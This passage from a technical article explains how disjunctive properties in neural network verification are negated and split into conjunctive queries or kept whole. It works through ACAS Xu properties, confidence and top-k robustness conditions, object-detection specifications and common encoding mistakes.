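# Disjunctive properties in neural network verification: splitting into conjunctive queries or keeping the "or"

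## Verification queries and where "or" enters them

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this, because it covers only finitely many inputs and the region usually contains infinitely many. The required behaviour is called a property, and a program that tries to prove it is called a verifier. A property is disjunctive if it contains an "or". For example, a controller must choose one of two safe actions, or the starting state may lie in any of several regions. Many verifiers accept only lists of conditions that must all hold, with no "or" among them. Someone with a disjunctive property must then either rewrite it in that form, usually as several separate problems, or find a verifier that accepts the "or" directly.

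### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

A trained network is a fixed function N that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns m numbers, y = N(x). Between input and output, it computes the values of hidden neurons layer by layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is called active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

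A property of N has two parts: a precondition that defines the allowed inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) states the goal as an implication: for every x, if x meets the precondition, then N(x) meets the postcondition. Following the custom in research on logical satisfiability, it then turns the implication into a search for a counterexample, which is an x that meets the precondition but whose output N(x) breaks the postcondition. The question of whether such an x exists is a query.

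The verifier returns sat (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists, and normally supplies it. It returns unsat (unsatisfiable), the desired answer, if there is no counterexample, which proves the property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition formally for the standard query language. A verifier can also run out of time and return neither answer.

A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat one, because anyone can run the network on the supplied input and look at the output. An unsat answer covers infinitely many inputs, so trusting it means trusting the verifier's reasoning. Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed program computes with rounded ones.

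Papers use different names for the output part of a query. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), the output condition Q is the negation of the desired property, so it describes bad behaviour, whereas a postcondition in the sense above describes good behaviour. Anyone who moves between papers or writes a query file by hand has to check which is meant, because mixing them up reverses the meaning of the answer.

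### Negation exchanges "and" and "or"

The verifier receives the postcondition in negated form, and negation changes the connectives. To break "A or B", an output must break A and also break B. To break "A and B", it is enough to break one of them. Suppose that a network has two outputs and at least one of them must stay at or below 5:

- Required: y₁ ≤ 5 **or** y₂ ≤ 5
- Searched for: y₁ > 5 **and** y₂ > 5

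The query no longer contains an "or", so a verifier that handles only "and" can take it directly. If the requirement had been that both outputs stay at or below 5, the verifier would have had to search for y₁ > 5 or y₂ > 5, because negating the "and" in the requirement puts an "or" in the query.

Robustness, one of the most familiar properties in the field, produces an "or" when it is negated. A classifier is robust around an image if every slightly altered copy keeps the image's label, which means that the right class scores higher than the first rival and the second rival and so on. The negation is an "or" over the rivals. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that benchmark authors had to encode robustness this way, as a disjunction that holds if any other class wins.

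The query negates the postcondition but keeps the precondition as it is, because a counterexample must be an allowed input. An "or" in the precondition therefore stays an "or" in the query.

The formula for the network also introduces "or", even though the user never writes it. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) expresses the whole satisfiability problem as a conjunction of a formula for the network, the input condition, and the negated output condition. The formula for the network contains one equation per neuron, and each ReLU equation y = max(0, z) means that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. Every query on a network with 300 ReLUs therefore includes 300 small disjunctions from the network, however simple the property is.

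Those hidden choices make verification hard. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete even when the conditions on inputs and outputs contain no "or". This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Their proof builds an "or" out of a ReLU. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With enough such pieces, a network can represent any instance of a standard hard logic problem. Every complete verifier for ReLU networks therefore already has some way to handle alternatives, but verifiers differ in whether they can use it for alternatives in the property.

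### Linear inequalities and normal forms

Conditions are built from linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 3. A comparison of two outputs, such as y₁ ≤ y₂, is also linear because it can be written as y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. A conjunction joins conditions with "and", while a disjunction joins alternatives, called disjuncts, with "or". The input region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input, so for n inputs it is a conjunction of 2n linear inequalities.

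A conjunctive query requires all its constraints to hold at once. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that verification work typically considers only conjunctions of linear constraints, and gives a small example with a five-input network. Two inputs must lie between 0.5 and 1, the other three between 0 and 0.5, and the output constraint is y₁ ≤ y₀. The query is satisfiable (sat) because the input (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) gives y₀ = 16.2 and y₁ = 7.4.

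Any combination of "and" and "or" can be written in either of two standard forms. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of "and"s, as in "(A and B) or (A and C)". Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of "or"s, as in "A and (B or C)", which is equivalent to the DNF example. DNF matters for splitting because each disjunct is a conjunctive query. The original query is sat if any of these queries is sat, and unsat if all of them are unsat.

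Both DNF and CNF appear in the literature on the same tools, again because of negation. Ladner and colleagues describe competition specifications, which define counterexamples, as disjunctions over conjunctions (DNF). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the property to be proved and rewrites it in CNF. The two descriptions agree, because a counterexample to the requirement "(A or B) and C" satisfies "(not A and not B) or not C". Each clause of the CNF requirement, once negated, becomes one disjunct of the DNF search.

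Negation also turns ≤ into a strict >, and some solvers accept only non-strict inequalities. Replacing > with ≥ in the query adds only boundary points. An unsat answer to the relaxed query still proves the property, but a sat answer may depend on the two sides of an inequality being exactly equal.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for these questions is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal manoeuvre advisories. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, and Katz and colleagues describe a prototype of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that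 no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the sampled points.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are clear-of-conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for MATLAB, multiplies the scores by −1, so it selects the highest score and reverses every comparison.

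The network chooses the advisory with the lowest of five scores, so even a short requirement stands for several inequalities. "The advisory must not be clear-of-conflict" means that at least one other score is lower. Its negation says that clear-of-conflict is at or below all four others, which is a single conjunctive query. "The advisory must be strong right" means that strong right is below all four others, and its negation is an "or" with four disjuncts. Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks, including one whose precondition joins two ranges of angle by "or" and another whose postcondition allows either of two advisories. Negating the second is more complicated than negating the 5-or-below example, because each allowed advisory is itself an "and" of comparisons. Negation removes the "or" between the two advisories but creates a new one within each.

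### Two kinds of verifier

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides verification methods into abstraction-based ones, which push a whole set of inputs through the network at once, and constraint-based ones, which write the network and the property as a system of constraints and solve it.

α,β-CROWN, the leading tool that grew out of the first approach, took first place at VNN-COMP 2026. Li and colleagues describe its basic task as showing that a function F(x) is positive everywhere on an input box. It does this by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a function by passing linear bounds through the layers. Working backwards, it starts with F as a weighted sum of the last layer's values, replaces those values with linear bounds in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. The tool needs a linear function of the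 outputs at the start because it propagates that function's weights first. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows how to supply these weights. To verify that a weighted sum c·y is at least b, one adds a final layer with weights c and constant −b, and checks whether its minimum is negative. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and bounds each again. It can divide the input box, or it can split on a ReLU, fixing it as active in one half and inactive in the other, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these smaller problems at a time.

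The second kind descends from satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver combines a search over logical alternatives with a procedure that decides whether a conjunction of constraints, such as linear inequalities, has a solution. Reluplex adapted this design to networks. A general solver can express each ReLU as an if-then-else, but may have to enumerate up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex instead treats the ReLU as a constraint in its own right. It lets a candidate solution violate some ReLUs temporarily and repairs them one by one. Only when a particular ReLU has needed repair five times does it make a case split, which means exploring one alternative and returning to the other later. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, two of the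 general solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Katz and colleagues attribute the gap to the general solvers' lack of direct ReLU support and their use of exact arithmetic. The comparison therefore shows how badly a solver can perform when it has no special means of handling the form in which alternatives are expressed, but it doesn't settle how solvers handle "or" in properties.

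Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks whether a set of linear and non-linear constraints is satisfiable. It starts from that set rather than from a single function to minimise. Users can freely add constraints on inputs, outputs or both, and the tool works out the network's layers from the constraints when it can. An "or" can be added as another constraint with several cases, much like a ReLU. Marabou came second at VNN-COMP 2023 and did not enter in 2026.

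The two kinds of verifier overlap more than the textbook division implies. Marabou runs a CROWN-style bound analysis by default at every new state of its search, and branch and bound lets α,β-CROWN reach a definite answer where bounding alone could not. They still differ in the queries they accept. A single linear function cannot express "y₁ > 5 or y₂ > 5", because the property has two sets of weights and linear arithmetic has no way to join them.

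One way around this is to build the "or" into the network. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* does this with a unit that takes a maximum, because at least one of several numbers is non-negative exactly when the largest of them is. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* describes the number of extra neurons as typically negligible compared with the size of the network. However, the alternatives become additional non-linear units, which the verifier must bound or split like the others.

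A query containing an "or" can be split before solving or left whole for the solver to handle. Splitting gives conjunctive queries that almost any verifier accepts, including fast ones, but there may be many of them, all about the same network. Even one can take hours. In 2017, Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per network on the 41 ACAS Xu networks for which it proved the first of the ten properties, which yields a single conjunctive query. A solver with native disjunction support accepts the "or" as a constraint inside one query, so it can reuse information it derives about the network across the alternatives. However, it has to branch on the property as well as on the ReLUs, and only measurement can show whether the reuse saves more time than the extra branching takes.

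## Turning a disjunctive output condition into conjunctive queries

Splitting a disjunctive output condition means negating it, rewriting the result in disjunctive normal form, and giving each disjunct to the verifier as a separate query, together with the input box. The rewriting happens before any verifier runs and needs only logic and simple arithmetic with inequalities. The number of queries depends on how the condition is written and how far it is simplified. For a controller with ten actions, three of them safe, mechanical rewriting produces 729 queries, but seven are enough.

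### The procedure

Each disjunct of a formula in DNF is a term. Six steps produce the terms:

1. Write the safe condition using "and", "or" and linear inequalities on the outputs.
2. Negate the whole condition.
3. Push the negation inward until it reaches the inequalities, exchanging "and" with "or" and turning every ≤ into a >.
4. Distribute "and" over "or": replace "A and (B or C)" with "(A and B) or (A and C)" until the formula is in DNF.
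5. Delete terms that contradict themselves and terms whose outputs the other terms already cover.
6. Count what remains: one query per term.

The tool CAISAR translates one specification into the input of several verifiers. *[NN_prover] Can convert to ONNX output terms* (Bobot, 2024), a change to its code, includes a test on an ACAS Xu network with the requirement y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ y₃. The negation, y₀ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, is already in DNF, and CAISAR produces two queries for Marabou. Both contain the same input limits, but one adds y₀ − y₁ ≥ 0 and the other adds y₂ − y₃ ≥ 0.

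One can count the terms without writing them out. After step 3, a single inequality counts as one term, an "or" adds the counts of its parts, and an "and" multiplies them. An "and" of k clauses, each an "or" of p inequalities, gives pᵏ terms. Negation turns each "or" in the safe condition into an "and", so the multiplication comes from the alternatives that the safe condition allows. Allowing more alternatives makes the condition easier for a network to meet but can produce more queries.

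### ACAS Xu property 8

Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Katz and colleagues require the network either to output clear-of-conflict or to continue advising weak left, which rules out a sharper left turn and any turn to the right. Sheikhi and Bak's *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* lists a weak turn as 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn as 3.0. The intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. These input limits form a single box, so every "or" in the query comes from the output condition.

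CAISAR's version of the property numbers the scores y₀ to y₄ in the order clear-of-conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. It treats an action as minimal if its score is at or below each of the others. The safe condition is then:

- (y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄) **or** (y₁ ≤ y₀ and y₁ ≤ y₂ and y₁ ≤ y₃ and y₁ ≤ y₄)

Steps 2 and 3 give:

- (y₁ < y₀ or y₂ < y₀ or y₃ < y₀ or y₄ < y₀) **and** (y₀ < y₁ or y₂ < y₁ or y₃ < y₁ or y₄ < y₁)

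In words, some action beats clear-of-conflict and some action beats weak left. Distribution pairs each of the four inequalities in the first bracket with each of the four in the second, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. Three of them matter in the end:

- WR: y₂ < y₀ and y₂ < y₁ (weak right beats both safe actions)
- SL: y₃ < y₀ and y₃ < y₁ (strong left beats both)
- SR: y₄ < y₀ and y₄ < y₁ (strong right beats both)

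The table has one cell for each of the 16 terms and shows which of these three cover it.

| | y₀ < y₁ | y₂ < y₁ | y₃ < y₁ | y₄ < y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ < y₀ | contradiction | WR | SL | SR |
| y₂ < y₀ | WR | **WR itself** | WR or SL | WR or SR |
| y₃ < y₀ | SL | WR or SL | **SL itself** | SL or SR |
| y₄ < y₀ | SR | WR or SR | SL or SR | **SR itself** |

The top left cell is a contradiction because two scores cannot each be below the other. The other cells in the first row and first column contain chains. For example, y₁ < y₀ and y₂ < y₁ give y₂ < y₁ < y₀, so weak right has a lower score than both safe actions and WR covers the term.

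The six remaining cells each involve two unsafe actions, as in y₂ < y₀ and y₃ < y₁. Neither WR nor SL covers this term alone, but together they do. If y₂ ≤ y₃, then y₂ is also below y₁ and the output belongs to WR. If y₃ < y₂, then y₃ is also below y₀ and the output belongs to SL. A program that deletes a term only when one other term covers it would keep these six and end with nine queries instead of three.

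MathWorks gets the same three comparisons without writing a DNF. Its example adds a small piece of network that merges the two safe scores into one, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Its networks have reversed signs, so the highest score is the one selected. Four outputs remain, and the property holds if the merged score is always higher than the other three. MathWorks found property 8 violated.

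### The count for n actions

More generally, suppose a controller issues the action with the lowest of n scores, and k of the actions are safe. Checking that an action has the lowest score takes n − 1 comparisons, so the negated condition is an "and" of k clauses with n − 1 alternatives each. Distributing the "and" over the alternatives gives (n − 1)ᵏ terms.

A violation, however, just means that the lowest score belongs to an unsafe action and no safe action ties with it. That unsafe action scores below all k safe ones. Conversely, if any unsafe action scores below all the safe ones, no safe action can be lowest. One term per unsafe action is enough, which makes n − k terms of k inequalities each. For the five ACAS Xu advisories the two counts are:

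| Safe actions | Terms after distribution | Terms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 64 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 |

With ten actions and three safe ones, distribution gives 9³ = 729 terms, although 7 are enough. Of the 729, 29 are contradictory because they contain a cycle. In another 357, a safe action loses to another safe action, and the resulting chain makes the term redundant. In the remaining 343, each safe action loses directly to an unsafe one. None of these covers another, so a program that compares terms in pairs stops at 343. Reducing them to 7 requires observing that some unsafe action has the lowest score of all the unsafe ones. It is easier to describe the unsafe outputs directly and start from the seven terms.

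Property 7 shows that the wording of a requirement can change the number of terms. It also concerns a large vertical separation, and Katz and colleagues require that the scores for strong left and strong right are never minimal. The negation is that strong left is minimal or strong right is minimal, which gives two terms of four inequalities each. Phrasing the same requirement as "the advisory must be clear-of-conflict, weak left or weak right", then negating it and distributing mechanically, would give 4³ = 64 terms. Having few terms does not guarantee easy queries, though. The input box for property 7 spans every angle and heading, and MathWorks had to raise its limit on splitting rounds from 150 to 500 before it found a violation.

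### Conditions on confidence

ACAS Xu conditions compare scores directly. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) adds a classifier's confidence to the postcondition. The confidence in a class is 100 times the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Relaxed robustness requires every slightly altered image to keep its label, unless the network's confidence in the new label is below a threshold τ.

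In one example, the network labels an image "horse" with 85.64% confidence. A small alteration changes the label to "deer", but with only 24.13% confidence, compared with 20.42% for "horse". The network is therefore not robust around this image in the ordinary sense, but it satisfies relaxed robustness with an 80% threshold because every counterexample has confidence below 80%.

Exponentials are not linear, so Afzal and colleagues replace the condition on confidence with one on the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. Dropping all other scores from the sum can only raise the computed confidence, so the true confidence is at most 100 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap smaller than δ = −ln(100/τ − 1) therefore guarantees a confidence below τ. For τ = 80%, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39.

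Let c be the correct class. The safe condition becomes:

- (for every class i, some other class j has yᵢ < yⱼ + δ) **or** (every class i other than c has yᵢ < y_c)

The first bracket means that no class leads by δ or more, and the second that the label is still c. The negation is:

- (some class i has yᵢ ≥ yⱼ + δ for every other class j) **and** (some class r other than c has y_r ≥ y_c)

With ten classes, the first bracket has ten choices of i and the second has nine choices of r, so distribution gives 90 terms. The nine terms with i = c are impossible when δ is positive, because they require y_c to exceed y_r by at least δ and y_r to be at least y_c. In the other 81, i is a wrong class and y_i already exceeds y_c by at least δ. The condition y_r ≥ y_c is therefore redundant when r = i, and when r is a different class, it can only shrink a region that the term with r = i already covers. This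 leaves one term for each wrong class i, which requires y_i to exceed every other output by at least δ. The number of terms falls from 90 to 9, or from m(m − 1) to m − 1 for m classes.

The contradiction depends on a positive δ, and δ is positive only if the threshold is above 50%. At or below 50%, the linear condition has no effect, because the highest score always leads by at least zero. The first bracket of the negation is then always true, which leaves ordinary robustness, with nine terms of one inequality each.

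With this replacement, nine unsat answers prove relaxed robustness, but a sat answer may come from an output whose confidence is below the threshold. Afzal and colleagues give a lower limit of 100 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−δ))% for the confidence of any counterexample. For ten classes and an 80% threshold, this is about 31%, so one has to compute the confidence of a reported counterexample before concluding that the property fails.

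Two other confidence properties in the same paper avoid the multiplication. Strong robustness requires the label to stay the same and its confidence to stay above a threshold. For ten classes, the linear form is an "and" of 18 comparisons, so its negation is an "or" of 18 single inequalities. Each rival class appears in two of them, and any output that satisfies the tighter one also satisfies the looser one, so only the nine looser inequalities are needed. Smoothness requires the confidence in the original label to stay between two limits. A breach of the upper limit gives one term with nine inequalities, and a breach of the lower limit gives nine terms with one inequality each. Either breach violates the property, so the counts add to ten terms.

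### Top-k conditions

A classifier's top-k set contains the k classes with the highest scores. Top-k robustness requires this set to stay the same under small changes to the image, although the order within it may change. The set changes when a class outside it overtakes a class inside it. With m classes in total, k are inside and m − k are outside, so the negated property is a disjunction of k(m − k) inequalities. For ten classes, this gives 9 inequalities for k = 1, 16 for k = 2, and 21 for k = 3.

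Top-k-relaxed robustness is a weaker property, but distributing its negation produces many more terms. The property holds if the top-k set stays the same for at least one k from 1 to K. An output violates it only by changing the top-k set for every k from 1 to K, so Afzal and colleagues write the negation as an "and" of K lists of alternatives. For K = 3, distribution gives 9 × 16 × 21 = 3,024 terms.

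Their printed formula allows the overtaking class to be any class other than the one it overtakes, including one already in the top-k set, but they assume in both their proof and their count of (m − k)·k that it comes from outside the set. Copying the formula literally would give 9 × 18 × 27 = 4,374 terms. The query would also be wrong, because it would treat a change of order within the set as a change of the set.

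Most of the 3,024 terms are redundant. Let a, b and c now be the classes originally in first, second and third place, and let o be any of the other seven. If o overtakes a, all three sets change, which gives seven terms of one inequality each. Now suppose no o overtakes a. If only b overtakes a, the top-2 set is still {a, b} and the property holds. If both b and c overtake a, the top-3 set is still {a, b, c} and the property also holds. The only other way to violate the property is for c to overtake a while some o overtakes b, which gives seven more terms of two inequalities each. These 14 terms are sufficient, and all of them are necessary. With K = 2, the same reasoning reduces 9 × 16 = 144 terms to 8, one for each class outside the original top two that might overtake a.

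A third variant, top-k-affinity, accepts an unchanged top-k set only if it lies within a user-specified group of similar classes. In an example with handwritten digits, the groups include {1, 7, 9} and {2, 7}, and the image shows a 7, with 9 as the network's second choice. The formula contains one list of alternatives for each combination of k and a group that contains the top-k set. Both groups contain 7, so for K = 2 the list for k = 1 appears twice, and distribution gives 9 × 9 × 16 = 1,296 terms. Removing the duplicate list first leaves 144 terms, which then reduce to the same 8.

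Afzal and colleagues cite exponential growth as one reason for not using DNF. Instead, they append layers to the network that compute whether the condition holds, and the number of added neurons grows linearly with the length of the formula. The counts above suggest that, for conditions on rankings, the exponential growth comes mostly from not simplifying the formula. However, someone has to find the simpler form and prove it equivalent, whereas the added layers can be built for any formula.

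### One correct box out of 845

In object detection, simplification cannot remove the disjunction. The YOLO benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2. Ladner and colleagues describe its output as 125 × 13 × 13 numbers, which encode five candidate bounding boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 boxes. In OpenVINO's documentation of a YOLOv2 model with the same output size, each box has 25 numbers, which fits the usual layout of four coordinates, one confidence value and 20 class scores. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold, however the image is perturbed.

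Suppose that a box is correct when its confidence exceeds the threshold and the right class scores higher than the 19 others. Each box then has an "and" of 20 inequalities, and the safe condition is an "or" of 845 such "and"s. A counterexample must violate at least one of the 20 inequalities for every box, so distributing the "and" over the "or"s gives 20⁸⁴⁵ conjunctive queries, roughly 10¹⁰⁹⁹. Even with two inequalities per box, there would be about 10²⁵⁴.

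The 16 terms for property 8 became 3 because both safe actions depended on the same five scores. Here each box has its own 25 outputs, and no inequality about one box implies anything about another. No term contradicts itself, and each allows some combination of outputs that no other term covers.

Competition specifications are in DNF, and no file could list this many terms. The benchmark must therefore use a shorter formulation, but Ladner and colleagues describe the property only in words. There are at least three ways to shorten it:

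- Test each box with a single inequality, for example on its confidence alone. The negation is then one conjunctive query with 845 inequalities.
- Name in advance the box that detects the object in the original image, and require that this box stays correct. This gives 20 terms. It is a stronger requirement, so unsat answers still prove the original property, but a sat answer may be a false alarm because another box could have taken over.
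- Add units to the network that compute the smallest of the 20 margins for each box. The box is correct when this number is positive, so the negation is again one query with 845 inequalities. The price is 19 extra ReLUs per box, or 16,055 in total.

The benchmark also stops at the raw outputs. Brückner (2026) points out that a complete detector then converts them into final boxes, removes overlapping candidates (non-maximum suppression), and often compares boxes by intersection over union. This ratio is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. In one of Brückner's examples, perturbing a runway image reduces it from 0.89 to 0.11. The ratio is not a linear function of the outputs, so a requirement on it must be made linear or moved into the network before the six steps can apply.

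### Mistakes in encoding

Errors in the translation are dangerous because the verifier then gives a correct answer to the wrong question. If a query covers too many outputs, the verifier can return sat for a harmless output, but checking the input it supplies against the original postcondition exposes the error. If the queries together cover too few outputs, they can all return unsat even though a counterexample exists, and there is no input to check.

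The simplest error is to submit the safe condition without negating it. The solver then returns sat for a well-behaved network and reports an ordinary safe input as a counterexample. A partial negation is worse. The CAISAR test requires y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ y₃. Reversing the inequalities but keeping the "and" gives a single query, y₀ > y₁ and y₂ > y₃, which misses every output that breaks only one of the two conditions, so an unsat answer does not prove the requirement. Misreading the network's sign convention can also produce the wrong query. For MathWorks' networks, WR would have to be y₂ > y₀ and y₂ > y₁. With the original signs, the query would be whether weak right can score worse than both safe actions, and the answer would probably be sat even for a good network.

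If the strong-left term is missing from property 8, the other two queries can both return unsat even though the network advises strong left, and nothing in the output shows that a query is missing. For example, VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the MATLAB toolbox NNV, has a loop that prints a separate verdict for each clause of a property file, so a reader who sees two "safe" verdicts could easily miss that there should be three. Losing an inequality from inside a term is less serious, because the term then covers more outputs. Sometimes it has no effect. In property 7, one can omit the comparison between strong left and strong right from both terms, because whichever is lower still scores lower than the three other actions.

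**Ties and strict inequalities.** "Always one of the safe actions" and "never one of the unsafe actions" are equivalent only when there are no ties. If clear-of-conflict and strong left share the lowest score, both are minimal in CAISAR's encoding. This output satisfies a condition like property 8, in which one of the safe actions must be minimal, but violates property 7, in which a strong turn must never be minimal. The advisory the aircraft receives depends on the code that picks the lowest score. If that code returns the first of several equal scores, the aircraft receives clear-of-conflict even though the output violates property 7.

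The negation of property 8 contains strict inequalities. Katz and colleagues note that extended versions of their linear-arithmetic procedure can handle these, but they omit the extensions from their description, and CAISAR's queries for Marabou use ≥ where the exact negation has >. Relaxing the inequalities before simplifying turns the contradictory term y₁ < y₀ and y₀ < y₁ into y₁ ≤ y₀ and y₀ ≤ y₁, which holds when the two safe scores are equal. A verifier could then report a counterexample in which both of the lowest-scoring actions are safe. Deleting contradictions before relaxing the inequalities avoids this. The corresponding terms in relaxed robustness do not have this problem, because the positive margin δ keeps them contradictory whether the inequalities are strict or not.

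Afzal and colleagues treat ties inconsistently. Their formula for top-k-relaxed robustness uses >, while their formula for top-k-affinity uses ≥ for the same kind of change. Their top-k set includes every class that scores at least as high as the kth, so a tie at the boundary can change the set, by putting more than k classes in it, without any class strictly overtaking another. Only a query with ≥ includes such outputs.

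The VNN-COMP organisers changed their rules for borderline cases in 2026. Previously, a counterexample could violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so sat and unsat could both count as correct for the same query. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the outputs satisfy the counterexample condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count as evidence against a tool that answered unsat.

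If a condition only compares scores with each other, its truth depends only on their ranking, so a short script can test the whole translation before the verifier runs. Five scores have 541 possible rankings, including ties, and the script checks for each one that at least one term holds exactly when the original postcondition fails. For property 8, the three terms pass this test with strict inequalities. With ≤ instead, they fail only for rankings in which a safe and an unsafe action tie for the lowest score.

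## Splitting a union of input regions

An "or" between input regions needs no negation, and each region becomes the input box of at least one conjunctive query. The hard parts are choosing the boxes, matching each with the right output conditions and making sure that together they cover every input the property applies to.

### Why a query has one box

Bound propagation ends with a linear function of the inputs, such as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, that never exceeds the quantity of interest within the box. The verifier can minimize this function over the box without a search, by setting each input with a positive weight to its lower limit and each input with a negative weight to its upper limit. The box also affects earlier steps, because the verifier replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds that depend on the range of values the neuron can receive.

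Splitting the union into two boxes gives every neuron two ranges, one per box. Suppose a neuron receives an angle θ that lies either between 0.7 and 3.14 or between −3.14 and −0.7. The ReLU returns θ for the positive angles and 0 for the negative ones, so neither box needs any approximation. In the smallest single box containing both, θ ranges from −3.14 to 3.14. The best straight upper bound rises from 0 at θ = −3.14 to 3.14 at θ = 3.14. At θ = −0.7 it allows values up to 1.22, although the ReLU returns 0. Merging the boxes therefore loosens the bounds even for inputs that were in the original union.

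### ACAS Xu property 6

Katz and colleagues describe property 6 in words as advising clear-of-conflict when the intruder is sufficiently far away. They tested it on the network for a previous advisory of clear-of-conflict and zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. The formal precondition is:

| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 12,000 to 62,000 feet |
| Angle to the intruder, θ | 0.7 to 3.141592 **or** −3.141592 to −0.7 radians |
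| Intruder's relative heading, ψ | −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Angles are measured counter-clockwise from straight ahead, so positive θ means that the intruder is on the left. The precondition excludes directions within 0.7 radians (40 degrees) of straight ahead. The remaining directions form one continuous arc, because π and −π both point directly behind the aircraft. The precondition needs an "or" only because the scale for θ breaks at that point. A scale from 0 to 2π would need only one interval, but the network takes angles between −π and π, and converting between the two scales would add a discontinuity for the verifier to handle.

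The enclosing box lets θ run from −3.141592 to 3.141592. This adds the missing 1.4 radians, or 22% of the new range, where the advisory ought to be different. With ψ close to −π, the intruder is flying in almost the opposite direction, so an intruder straight ahead is on a head-on course. If the aircraft are 12,000 feet apart and both flying at 1,200 feet per second, they meet in five seconds. A network that advises a turn here is correct, but a verifier working on the enclosing box can return this situation as a counterexample.

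Such an answer leaves property 6 undecided. If the reported θ lies outside the gap, the counterexample is genuine, so one comparison distinguishes the two cases. An unsat answer for the enclosing box also holds for both original boxes, because the enclosing box contains them. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the same relation between queries and calls it refinement. One query refines another if its allowed inputs are a subset of the other's and the outputs that satisfy its constraints are too. The paper proves that dividing the input region always produces refinements.

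Trying the enclosing box first can save queries if the network should behave the same way in the gap, but for property 6 it would probably waste time. It could also lose points in competition. Ladner and colleagues report that an incorrect result at VNN-COMP 2026 lost 150 points, while a correct one earned 10.

The exact treatment uses both boxes. Clear-of-conflict is the only safe action, so the negated output condition has four terms, one for each other advisory:

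- θ from 0.7 to 3.141592, with y₁ < y₀, y₂ < y₀, y₃ < y₀ or y₄ < y₀: four queries
- θ from −3.141592 to −0.7, with the same four alternatives: four queries

Each of the eight queries has ten input limits and one output inequality.

A verifier that divides the input box during branch and bound already handles many boxes, so it can readily start with two. Cutting the enclosing box at −0.7 and 0.7 and discarding the middle piece would leave exactly the two boxes of property 6. The α,β-CROWN settings that MathWorks lists for ACAS Xu turn on input splitting and use a batch size of 1,000, so two boxes would take up only a small part of a batch.

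### Regions with their own output conditions

In property 6, the same advisory is correct in both regions. Other specifications give each region its own postcondition. One example is the learned index benchmark in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A database index converts a key into the position of the matching record on disk, and a learned index does this with a neural network. The benchmark's network F takes the key as its only input and was trained on a database of 150,000 keys.

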